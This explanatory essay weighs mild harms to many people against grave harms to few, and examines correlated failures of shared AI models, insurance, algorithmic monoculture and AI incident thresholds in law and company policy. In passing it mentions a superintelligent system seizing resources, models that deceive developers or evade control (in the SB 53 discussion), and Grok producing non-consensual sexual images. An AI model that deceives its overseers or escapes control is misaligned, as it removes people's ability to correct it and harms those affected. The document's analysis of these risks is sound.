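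Alastair Norcross argues in *Comparing Harms* (1997) that enough mild headaches can outweigh a death. He uses a chain of comparisons. One death is less bad than some large number of mutilations, which are less bad than some larger number of lesser injuries, and so on through broken ankles and sprains to mild headaches. If "better than" is *transitive*, meaning that A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, then one death is less bad than some enormous number of headaches. To avoid this conclusion, one must reject transitivity or find a point in the chain where no number of the lesser harms can outweigh the greater one. Norcross considers both options unattractive. He asks whether anyone can honestly believe that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every other sentient being in the universe.

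Norcross adds that most people already accept a similar trade of some deaths for the sake of convenience. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would very probably save many lives each year, yet most people don't think the country is obliged to impose one. He considers the reply that drivers benefit from higher limits and accept the danger, and answers that some victims are pedestrians, or people who never go near a car but die from the extra pollution.

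Carlson (2008) replies in *Aggregating harms* that the main argument depends on a false assumption and that the comparison with speed limits is dubious. One assumption that could certainly fail is that the chain ever reaches a headache. If each harm is slightly milder than the last but the steps keep shrinking, the chain could go on forever without getting below, say, a broken leg. Norcross's examples take large steps, so he can answer that people accept every comparison he needs. The weakest comparison is probably in the middle, where the harm changes from a lasting disability to an injury that heals.

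Alex Voorhoeve defends a compromise in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (2015). He considers a health manager who can either save one young adult's life or prevent many lesser harms. He thinks that enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh the death, but that no number of day-long headaches can. On his view, a lesser harm counts only if it is *relevant* to the strongest competing one. He sets aside the irrelevant harms and adds up the rest according to their strength.

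His test for relevance compares two people at a time. Someone who could either prevent their own paraplegia or save a stranger's life is allowed to prevent the paraplegia, so paraplegia is relevant to death. Letting a stranger die to avoid a headache would be wrong, so a headache is irrelevant to death. The test gives the rule a principled basis, although people will still disagree about harms in between, such as losing a finger.

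Many people seem to share Voorhoeve's judgements. He reports an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students at the London School of Economics and members of a philosophers' mailing list. About 64% agreed with both of his judgements, 31% said that neither harm could outweigh the death, and 4% said that both could. Voorhoeve warns that the sample is not representative and probably includes too many people interested in the subject. Agreement among philosophers also doesn't show that the judgements are consistent.

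The compromise can produce odd results when each side includes harms of different sizes. *On Limited Aggregation* states the view with a clause that makes a claim's relevance depend on the strongest competing claim. Suppose that headaches are relevant to a sprained ankle, so that preventing a million headaches is better than preventing one sprain. If one death is then added to each side, the headaches and the sprain are both irrelevant compared with a death, and the two options become equally good. Adding the same harm to both sides has changed the answer. Voorhoeve's paper doesn't cover this case, because it considers only choices in which all the claims on a side are relevant or all are irrelevant, whereas a company comparing real flaws would often face mixtures.

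The table shows which outcome is worse on each view. For contrast, it includes *maximin*, the rule that one should always do the most for whoever is worst off.

| View | Ten million day-long headaches or one death | Ten million cases of paraplegia or one death |
|---|---|---|
| Norcross: add up all harms | The headaches, if ten million are enough | The paraplegia |
| Parfit: never ignore small harms to many people | The headaches, if ten million are enough | The paraplegia |
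| Scanlon: compare individuals' objections | The death | Probably the paraplegia, since he lets numbers count when harms are close in severity |
| Voorhoeve: add up relevant harms only | The death | The paraplegia, if ten million are enough |
| Maximin | The death | The death |

A rare death is not a mild harm on any of these views. If each unit of harm from Product A were a death, each user's yearly risk would be 1 in 100,000, but about 10,000 users would die each year. A contractualist has to decide whether to consider the billion weak objections users could make beforehand or the 10,000 very strong ones the victims could make afterwards. Voorhoeve's paper doesn't answer this, because it covers only choices whose results are certain.

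Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, uses risk to compare headaches with death in fewer steps. It is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since that risk would kill five of them on average. It is also better for five million people each to run that risk than for all of them to have a moderate headache for a day. So one death is better than five million such headaches.

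The step from risk to headaches is plausible when people take a small risk to spare themselves pain, but much less so when one person bears the risk and another avoids the headache. The argument therefore works better for a chatbot whose users get both the benefits and the dangers than for a tool that saves officials time but whose mistakes harm people who never chose to use it.

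## When one flaw causes many failures at once

The yearly harm from Product A, the invented chatbot with a billion users, stays close to its average only if users are harmed independently of one another. That is doubtful because they all use the same model, and every copy has the same flaws. *Correlated failure*, in which failures tend to occur together because they share a cause, is therefore likely. In the simplest case, correlation leaves the average harm unchanged but makes the worst years much worse.

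### Why copies of a model fail together

When a company serves a model to a new customer, it runs the same *weights*, the numbers set in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A second copy therefore can't provide an independent check on the first. A model's output is usually partly random, so two copies can answer the same question differently, but if the weights make a wrong answer likely, it is likely for everyone who asks.

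Updates also reach many customers at the same time, as the flawed GPT-4o update did, and experience with the older version does not protect them. Repairs are faster for the same reason, since a company can restore the old model for everyone at once.

Even different models can fail together if one company runs them, because an outage, a stolen password or a faulty safety filter may affect all of its products. Customers can't always see the connection. A clinic might buy a note-taking tool and a booking assistant from two vendors without knowing that both send their requests to the same model.

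Still, users of the same model don't necessarily share every failure. A mistake about tax law doesn't affect a restaurant that uses the model to translate menus, and two accountants may ask about different taxes, so the mistake may affect only one of them.

### The variance of the total loss

Suppose *n* firms use the same model, and each has a probability *p* of a failure that costs it *L* in a given year. The average total loss is *n* × *p* × *L*. How far the total strays from that average depends on its *variance*, which is the square of the standard deviation:

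variance of total loss = n·p(1−p)·L²·[1 + (n−1)r]

Here *r* is the correlation between the failures of any two firms. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The formula adds up *n* variances, one for each firm, of p(1−p)L², and n(n−1) *covariances*, one for each firm with every other firm, of r·p(1−p)L². With 10,000 firms, the sum has 10,000 variances and almost 100 million covariances, so even a tiny correlation matters.

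The table uses invented figures, with *n* = 10,000, *p* = 0.001 and *L* = 1.

| Correlation *r* | Mean loss a year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | About 3 |
| 0.001 | 10 | About 10 |
| 0.01 | 10 | About 32 |
| 0.1 | 10 | About 100 |
| 1 | 10 | About 316 |

If failures among the 10,000 firms are uncorrelated, between 4 and 17 firms fail in almost every year. If failures are perfectly correlated, no firm fails in 999 years out of 1,000, and all 10,000 fail in the remaining year.

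Adding more firms reduces the standard deviation relative to the mean only if their failures are independent. With a hundred times as many firms, the mean loss would be 1,000. At *r* = 0, the standard deviation would be about 32, or 3% of the mean, down from 32%. At *r* = 0.1, the standard deviation would remain about ten times the mean, however many firms joined.

The standard deviation also doesn't fully describe the *tail*, the rare outcomes in which total harm is far above average. In one case, a shared flaw makes 1,000 firms fail about once a century, and no firms fail in other years. In another, about nine firms fail independently each year, and all 10,000 fail once in 10,000 years. Both cases have a mean of 10 failures a year, a standard deviation of about 100 and a correlation of about 0.1. An insurer with enough money for 2,000 losses would survive the first case indefinitely, but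 the second would eventually ruin it. With enough for only 500 losses, it would be ruined about once a century in the first case and once in 10,000 years in the second.

Published correlations may differ from the *r* in this formula, which is the correlation between failures. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives each model a hidden score that combines a factor common to all models with noise specific to that model, and counts an error whenever the score falls below a threshold. The correlation between hidden scores can be much higher than the correlation between failures, particularly when failures are rare. If each model fails once in 1,000 times, a hidden correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an *r* of only about 0.05. Even that *r* raises the standard deviation in the table from 3 to a little over 70.

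### How often different models make the same mistakes

A firm might hope to avoid correlated failure by choosing a different model from its competitors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether different models make different errors. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. They also had 20 models rate how well the résumé matched the job description in 1,800 pairs.

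For each pair of models, Kim and colleagues counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions they both missed. On Helm, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

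Models agreed more often when they came from the same company, shared an architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, sharing a company raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, other things being equal, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised it by about 5. Choosing another supplier may therefore protect buyers less than they expect, especially if they choose among the most accurate models.

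Faulty answer keys might explain part of the effect of accuracy. If the key to a question is wrong, two accurate models that both give the correct answer count as making the same mistake.

This agreement rate also differs from *r*. It measures whether two models fail in the same way when both fail, whereas *r* measures whether they fail on the same occasions. If two models failed independently but always gave the same wrong answer when both failed, their agreement rate would be 100% and their *r* would be 0.

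Newer studies find similar overlap in particular fields. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered legal questions incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. If 15 models were each right only 70% of the time but erred independently, a majority of them would be right about 95% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but 15 random guesses among four options would include the right answer about 98.7% of the time. The paper therefore goes too far in concluding from the 98.4% figure that the group as a whole "knows" the answer.

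*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasting 568 events had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among people. The comparison is rough because the human range comes from earlier research, not from people answering the same questions. Some correlation is also unavoidable in forecasting, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

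Shared errors also weaken the common safeguard of having one model check another. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given, so it overrated models that were less accurate than itself. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with "decision models", which are cheaper and faster AI judges, and finds that the two tend to make the same errors. The language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The cause might be shared training, overly literal reading or disagreement among the human raters, but the data aren't enough to tell which.

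There is also evidence that a model's errors are not always correlated. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested whether a model that gets one question wrong tends to get certain others wrong too. Ali detected no such pattern within a single model when drawing the answers independently, but did find one when all the questions in a run shared a random seed (the number that fixes a model's random choices) or the same worked examples in the prompt.

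If deployed products behave similarly, two firms that ask the same model about unrelated subjects will usually fail almost independently. Failures would then be highly correlated mainly among firms that ask similar questions or whose vendor puts the same instructions before every request. However, a bad update or an outage can affect firms regardless of what they ask.

### Why insurers worry about shared models

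Insurers depend on *r* being low. Kevin Kalinich, who leads work on intangible assets at the insurance broker Aon, told US senators in *Testimony of Kevin Kalinich* (2025) that traditional insurance relies on "uncorrelated, diversifiable risk pools". He later told the Financial Times, as Tom's Hardware reports, that the industry could bear a $400 million or $500 million loss from one company's misfiring AI agent, but not a thousand losses at once from an AI provider's mistake.

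A thousand losses of $500,000 each come to $500 million, the same as one loss of that size, so the number of losses can't be the whole problem. But ten thousand losses of $1 million would come to $10 billion, and an insurer might not see them coming. Insurers often don't know which models their clients use, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. An insurer could believe it had spread its risk across hospitals, banks and law firms when all of them depended on one model.

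Many insurers are responding by preparing to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. More than 60 insurance groups have applied to use AI exclusions, and state regulators have approved over 80% of requests, according to CSIS. W. R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. That wording would remove cover for widespread events and also for one chatbot's mistake at one firm, which is the kind of loss insurers can pool. Some insurers may never apply the exclusions, and AIG told regulators that it had no immediate plans to use its own.

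A smaller group of insurers sells cover made for AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Eight products publicly claimed to cover *hallucination*, in which a model presents false information as fact. None covered the combined losses that one widely used model could cause across many insurers. The comparison relied mostly on public descriptions, which may differ from the contracts.

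Several proposals would have governments pay for the largest losses. CSIS recommends a scheme based on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which made nuclear power insurable in the United States. AI companies and their insurers would pay the first part of a loss, an industry fund would pay the next, and the federal government would pay only what remained. Congress would draft the scheme now but wait for better data on losses before setting it up. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the summary of a 2026 industry report, also suggests a jointly owned insurer for AI developers, and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster occurs.

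The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures AI agents, wrote the industry report with co-authors at other organisations. The report outlines a private layer of about $500 million and an industry fund in the low tens of billions. It also describes a severe event with direct losses of about $100 billion. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, published by Insurance Business, notes that this is a scenario, not a forecast. If the fund held $30 billion, taxpayers could face nearly $70 billion of that loss.

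Nuclear power is an imperfect model for such a scheme. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all at known sites and under one regulator, so officials can easily establish that an accident has happened. A flaw in a popular AI model could cause losses at thousands of firms in different industries, and lawyers could argue for years over whether those losses counted as one event. CSIS therefore wants the law to define in advance which failures qualify and who decides.

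The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think worries about insuring AI will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialist market to develop as it did for cyberattacks. CSIS replies that if they are right, the government would never have to pay out on a guarantee, and the guarantee would cost nothing. But a guarantee can make companies less careful even if nobody ever claims on it, and the AIUC report itself warns that the American guarantee for terrorism losses has had this effect.

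Almost everyone arguing for special arrangements has some commercial interest in them. Aon arranged insurance for OpenAI, and Kalinich is a co-author of the AIUC report. AIUC's chief executive predicts a $500 billion market for insuring AI agents, according to Fortune (2025). The non-profit Fathom, which sponsored the CSIS research, developed the system of independent verification that CSIS recommends. These interests are a reason to be cautious about estimates of how large the losses could be, though they don't make the arithmetic of correlation wrong. The exclusions are somewhat better evidence that insurers are worried, because an insurer that refuses to cover a risk gives up the premiums. But they show only that insurers can't price the risk confidently, which doesn't mean the risk is large.

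### When a shared system makes the average worse

In the variance formula, correlation changes the spread of losses but not their mean. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that sharing an algorithm can also lower the average quality of decisions, even if the algorithm never breaks down. They use *algorithmic monoculture* to mean many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, by analogy with a region that grows a single crop.

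In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. A firm can rank the candidates with its own reviewers, or it can use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, each hiring the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. If both use their own reviewers, the second firm has an independent ranking and gets its reviewers' first choice unless the first firm has already hired that person.

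The invented scores below show the average quality of a firm's hire.

| | Rival uses its own reviewers | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses its own reviewers** | 76.5 | 75.5 |
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 78 | 76 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. They score 76, but would have scored 76.5 if neither had adopted it.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen under two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings put different candidates first, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the firm that hires first uses a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, then however accurate the human reviewers are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would rationally adopt even though their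 combined result would be worse.

The theorem doesn't apply to every better algorithm. A nearly perfect one would lead the firms to the two best candidates, and independent reviewers couldn't improve on that. The model is also very simple, since candidates accept any offer and are worth the same to both firms. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. Applicants may even benefit on average. Kim and colleagues cite work by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, who argue that firms still hire a similar number of people under monoculture, while applicants who get offers have more choice of where to work.

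An average can hide serious harm to the people whom every firm rejects. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, each firm interviewed the top quarter of its ranking. If 20 firms ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. All the firms used the same job description, so some of those applicants probably deserved to be turned down, and the 20% is not an error rate. But someone whom the models misjudge may go months without work after twenty rejections, when a single rejection might have been only a nuisance.

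### When damage rises with the number affected

The expected-harm formula is reliable only if its mean severity includes mass failures. An analyst who measures the damage from isolated failures and scales it up may get a total that is far too low, because people cope with isolated failures by relying on help that a mass failure would exhaust.

Suppose a region has 100 repair crews, each of which can restore one firm's systems a day, and a firm loses £1,000 for each day until its repair is complete. If 100 firms fail on the same day, each loses £1,000. If 10,000 fail together, the last waits 100 days and the average firm waits 50.5, so the total is £505 million. Multiplying 10,000 by the usual £1,000 would give £10 million. Once the crews are fully occupied, doubling the number of failures roughly quadruples the damage. (These figures are invented.)

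Other backups can run out in the same way. A hospital whose software fails can send patients to a neighbouring hospital, unless a shared fault like the one in the CrowdStrike outage has disabled the neighbour's software too. Failures can also spread to systems that don't have the fault. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) cites research on networks in which a local failure overloads other parts and makes them fail too.

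When damage rises faster than the number of failures, correlation increases the expected damage as well as its spread. If damage grew with the square of the number of firms hit, the 10,000 firms in the earlier table would have an expected damage of about 110 units a year at *r* = 0, about 10,100 at *r* = 0.1 and 100,000 at *r* = 1. Each firm's chance of failure would be the same in all three cases.

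Wide exposure sometimes lowers severity instead. When a fault affects millions of people, someone is likely to notice it quickly, and the provider has a strong reason to fix it. OpenAI began withdrawing the GPT-4o update within days, while a fault confined to a few offices might last for years.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Harms of different kinds can also make one another worse. For example, an AI-written rumour that a bank is about to fail might cost the bank £1 million, and so might an AI error that shuts its app for an afternoon. If both happened on the same afternoon, customers who couldn't reach their money might believe the rumour and start a run that destroyed the bank, a far greater loss than the £2 million total of the two separate costs.

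The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh applies this idea to *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or of a decline humanity could never recover from. She calls a risk *decisive* if it would come from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources to pursue a badly chosen goal. An *accumulative* risk comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a further event causes an irreversible collapse.

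In the decisive case, one system reaches nearly everything that matters, and nothing else is strong enough to stop it. In the accumulative case, different AI systems damage different parts of society, such as markets, elections or public trust. Each part depends on the others to recover, so society becomes less able to correct mistakes as the damage builds up. Kasirzadeh claims that these small harms together cause a much larger one. That differs from the argument over whether enough headaches can outweigh a death, because the headaches remain separate however many there are.

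Her main illustration is a scenario set in 2040. Fake media have made people distrust official information, insecure household devices have given attackers a way in, and automation has left many people without work. Governments surveil their citizens and infringe their rights. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and people no longer know whom to believe. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and they drift into war.

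The scenario illustrates the mechanism clearly, but it is weaker support for the claim that small harms are enough. Kasirzadeh writes that a "modest perturbation" could bring down a society that has become fragile, but an attack that blacks out three continents would be a catastrophe even in a healthy society. Much of the initial damage comes from that one attack, and the earlier harms explain why the world fails to recover.

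Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without causing human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. Her reply supports the claim that a crisis can spread worldwide, but not that the damage would be permanent. Connections also help with recovery, since a country in trouble can get food, money or expertise from elsewhere. Her case therefore depends on a crisis that weakens almost every country at once, so that few can help.

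The other objection is that nobody could track or predict how so many small disruptions interact. Kasirzadeh answers that acknowledging this complexity is an advantage because it directs attention to warning signs. She proposes a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share what they find, and recommends computer simulations to test and refine the hypothesis. Both would be useful, but they need a rough estimate of how much damage a society can absorb, and she leaves setting such thresholds to later work. Without a threshold, a run of small harms would fit her hypothesis whether or not it led to collapse, since defenders could always say the threshold had not yet been reached.

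## How laws, incident scales and company thresholds treat the two measures

Kasirzadeh left open how much accumulated damage would be too much. Lawmakers and AI companies have still had to set thresholds, and what a threshold counts largely determines which harms a regulator hears about. Some laws apply once a service has enough users, whether or not it has harmed any of them. Others depend on what a model is used for or the damage it has done, and a few definitions combine the two approaches.

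### Thresholds based on the number of users

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms and search engines, places its strictest duties on services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, which enforces those duties, designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

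ChatGPT's search function averaged about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to 31 March 2026, more than three times the threshold of 45 million, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (2026). Roblox, a games platform that the Commission designated on the same day, reported 46.6 million, so a count 4% lower would have put it below the threshold. The Commission can withdraw a designation if a service stays below the threshold for a year.

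The duties that follow from the threshold address harm, although the threshold itself does not measure it. A designated service must assess and reduce risks to minors, elections, fundamental rights and users' physical and mental well-being. It must also pay for a yearly outside audit and give approved researchers access to data. Those researchers could help estimate harm rates for ChatGPT that only OpenAI can calculate today.

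It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it answers questions both with and without searching the web, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* (2026). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the 159.1 million are users of the search function and only part of ChatGPT's European audience. They compare the case to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its private messages. They also argue that OpenAI may have to assess ordinary chat anyway, as a "related system". Whether ordinary chat is covered matters because people who confide in a chatbot about suicide or a failing marriage often have no reason to search the web.

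The EU's AI Act also counts users, but only as one of several criteria. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". Regulators presume that a model qualifies if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, a figure that measures neither users nor damage. The Commission can designate other models using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of registered end-users. The annex sets no minimum for end-users, but regulators presume that a model has a high impact through its reach once it is available to "at least 10 000 registered business users" in the EU.

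Counting businesses is a rough way to capture indirect exposure, because the presumption applies equally whether each business serves few customers or many. In a hypothetical example, if 10,000 firms each used a model to serve 100 customers, its output would reach a million people. If each firm served 10,000 customers, it would reach 100 million.

### Thresholds based on use and on harm

A different part of the AI Act classes systems as high-risk according to their purpose. Annex III lists these purposes, including screening job applicants, marking exams, judging creditworthiness, deciding who gets public benefits and controlling parts of the electricity supply. The number of people affected doesn't matter at this stage, so a recruitment tool that screens 50 applicants a year is on the list, but a chatbot that 50 million people use to discuss their health may not be.

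The list has an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they do not end up "materially influencing the outcome of decision making". This raises the same difficulty as the American test of whether AI is the "principal basis" for a decision, although "materially influencing" should cover more systems. An amending law, the 2026 Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

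Under Article 3(49) of the Act, an incident is "serious" if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health";
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

One victim is enough to meet the first of these criteria, whereas ten million mild headaches would not meet it because no individual suffers serious harm. Breadth instead shortens the reporting deadline. The provider of a high-risk system normally has at most 15 days to report a serious incident, or ten if someone has died, but only two for a "widespread infringement", which harms people's collective interests in several countries.

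### Definitions that use both measures

Article 7 of the EU AI Act sets out what the Commission must consider when adding new uses to the high-risk list. The criteria include how widely people use a system, how far it acts autonomously, and whether those affected can realistically opt out. The Commission must also consider the potential extent of the harm, "in particular in terms of its intensity and its ability to affect multiple persons", and how easily someone could correct or reverse the outcome.

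This test is close to the UN's scale, scope and irremediability, with integration depth added. It separates the two measures more clearly than any other legal test here. The Commission must decide whether a new use is at least as risky as those already on the list, but the Act has no formula for comparing a mild harm to many people with a grave harm to a few. The Commission also compares whole categories of use, so once a category is on the list, a tool with ten users has the same classification as one with ten million.

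The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) combines the measures differently. The risk must come from a model's most advanced capabilities and have a significant effect on the EU market, either "due to their reach" or due to "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, rights or society. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the businesses that build on the model. A risk with wide reach can therefore qualify without evidence of damage, but a damaging risk must still be able to spread. A model that could do grave harm at only one laboratory would not easily fit the definition.

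### California's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, regulates the most capable AI models and covers much larger losses. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

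Mild injuries can't meet the first limit, however many people suffer them, because only deaths and serious injuries count. Small financial losses do add up, and $150 from each of ten million people is $1.5 billion. That loss could meet the definition if a model stole the money in one attack, but not if bad advice caused it, because that kind of loss isn't listed.

Grave harms can also fall short of the threshold if they happen separately. Suppose a flaw in a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides after 60 unrelated conversations. The total is above 50, but if each death is its own incident, no incident involves more than one. Whether the threshold is met therefore depends largely on whether "incident" means the flaw or the conversation. Insurers could face a similar dispute over whether a thousand losses are one event.

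SB 53 can require a company to report incidents that fall below the 50-person limit. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) note in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that the theft of a model's weights counts if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count before anyone has confirmed any harm. Other incidents fall between these triggers, and the paper gives the example of a cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users but stays below both 50 casualties and $1 billion.

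There is still a good case for narrow thresholds. A company can usually tell whether more than 50 people have died, but lawyers could disagree about whether a user's distress amounts to "serious harm to a person's health". A low threshold could also make the most urgent reports harder to find. If OpenAI had to report every ChatGPT user its software flagged for signs of suicidal planning, it would file more than a million reports a week. An agency with 100 staff who each read 50 reports a day would read 25,000 in a five-day week.

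These arguments justify a high threshold for emergency reports, but they are a weaker reason to collect nothing about smaller harms, because a company could report those as totals in a quarterly table. The table would give the number of contacts, the estimated harm rate and how it was estimated, and a regulator could read it in an afternoon. The DSA's yearly risk assessments could develop into something like this for the largest services, though the law doesn't require such a table.

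### Counting clients and grouping incidents in finance

European banks and insurers already report failures of their computer systems under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which lets moderate harm to many people count as a "major" incident. In general, an incident that affects a critical service is major if it passes at least two thresholds. These include more than 10% of a service's clients or more than 100,000 clients affected, a duration of over 24 hours, effects in at least two EU countries, and a cost above €100,000. Gomez and colleagues consider this a practical middle way between the vague wording of the AI Act and the very high figures in SB 53.

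DORA also requires firms to group repeated incidents that have the same root cause. Suppose a bank with five million clients uses an AI model to process payments, and the same flaw delays payments for 30,000 clients on each of four occasions in six months. Each episode lasts an hour, stays within one country and costs the bank €30,000. No episode passes any of the thresholds above. Together they affect 120,000 clients, if they are different people each time, and cost €120,000, so the group passes two. (The bank and its figures are invented.)

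Each firm groups only its own incidents, which is a limitation when many firms share a model. If one flaw in the model affected 2,000 clients at each of 500 banks, a million people in all, every bank might correctly conclude that it had nothing to report. Only the model's supplier or a supervisor who compared the banks' records could see the whole pattern.

### What AI companies count as severe harm

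AI companies have mostly set their own thresholds far above the legal ones. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, similarly used thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

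Both companies set thresholds for what a model can do, such as giving substantial help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. They require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a threshold, without waiting for losses of that size. A model can therefore reach a threshold before it has any customers. This is sensible for irreversible harms. It also means that the number of users has little effect on which safeguards these policies require.

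OpenAI's 2025 revision makes gradual harm especially hard to include. To qualify as a tracked category, a risk must lead to severe harm that is either nearly instantaneous or impossible to remedy, among other conditions. The revision also removed persuasion from the tracked categories and left it to other policies. Harm from a chatbot that slowly made millions of people more gullible would probably not qualify until it was very hard to reverse.

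This focus has drawn criticism for some time. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) reviewed the frameworks that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had then published. They found that the frameworks concentrated on catastrophic events, especially misuse, and left out slower effects such as large-scale discrimination or the decline of democratic norms. An early draft of the Berkeley paper focused similarly on capabilities, and the team broadened it after workshops with outside experts. The broader list is harder to apply, partly because nobody can test a model for "deterioration of democratic norms" before release the way a company can test whether it gives useful instructions for a weapon.

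The table compares these thresholds using two invented outcomes.

| Rule or policy | What triggers it | A day-long headache for ten million people | One death |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, strictest duties | 45 million monthly users in the EU | Irrelevant, since only users count | Irrelevant |
| AI Act, high-risk list | A listed use | Irrelevant, since only the use counts | Irrelevant |
| AI Act, serious incident | Death, serious harm to health or another listed outcome | No | Yes |
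| SB 53, catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident of a listed kind | No | No |
| OpenAI, severe harm (2025) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No, unless the economic cost is enormous | No |

DORA is not in the table because it covers failures of financial services. An outage that inconvenienced ten million bank clients would easily exceed DORA's client threshold.

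### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested how well a set of rules could detect different kinds of harm. They drew on laws from AI, finance, public health and other fields to design a framework for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. It has eight criteria:

1. Was AI a cause?
2. Is the incident outside the framework's scope, as some military uses may be?
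3. Is it one of a few types that need an immediate response, such as help with a biological weapon or the theft of a model's weights?
4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents?
5. What kind of harm occurred, and was it severe?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Has permanent damage in one country had effects in others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a wider weakness?

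The team considered adding the size of the affected population as a criterion but rejected it because they saw it as an input to severity. The framework therefore doesn't measure breadth separately, though it does treat irreversibility as its own criterion.

They then worked through ten incidents by hand. Five warranted escalation, two an alert and three no international response. The framework worked best on sudden, individually severe events, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Claude, and less well on harms that built up from many small cases.

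One of the difficult cases involved xAI's chatbot, Grok. Thousands of people, acting independently, used its image generator to make sexualised pictures of real people without their consent, and some of the pictures showed children. At the peak, Grok produced about 6,700 such images an hour. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a single image might rate only 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, while the whole pattern would rate 4 or 5. A rule applied to one image at a time would never have escalated the case, but the fourth criterion allowed the team to assess the images together.

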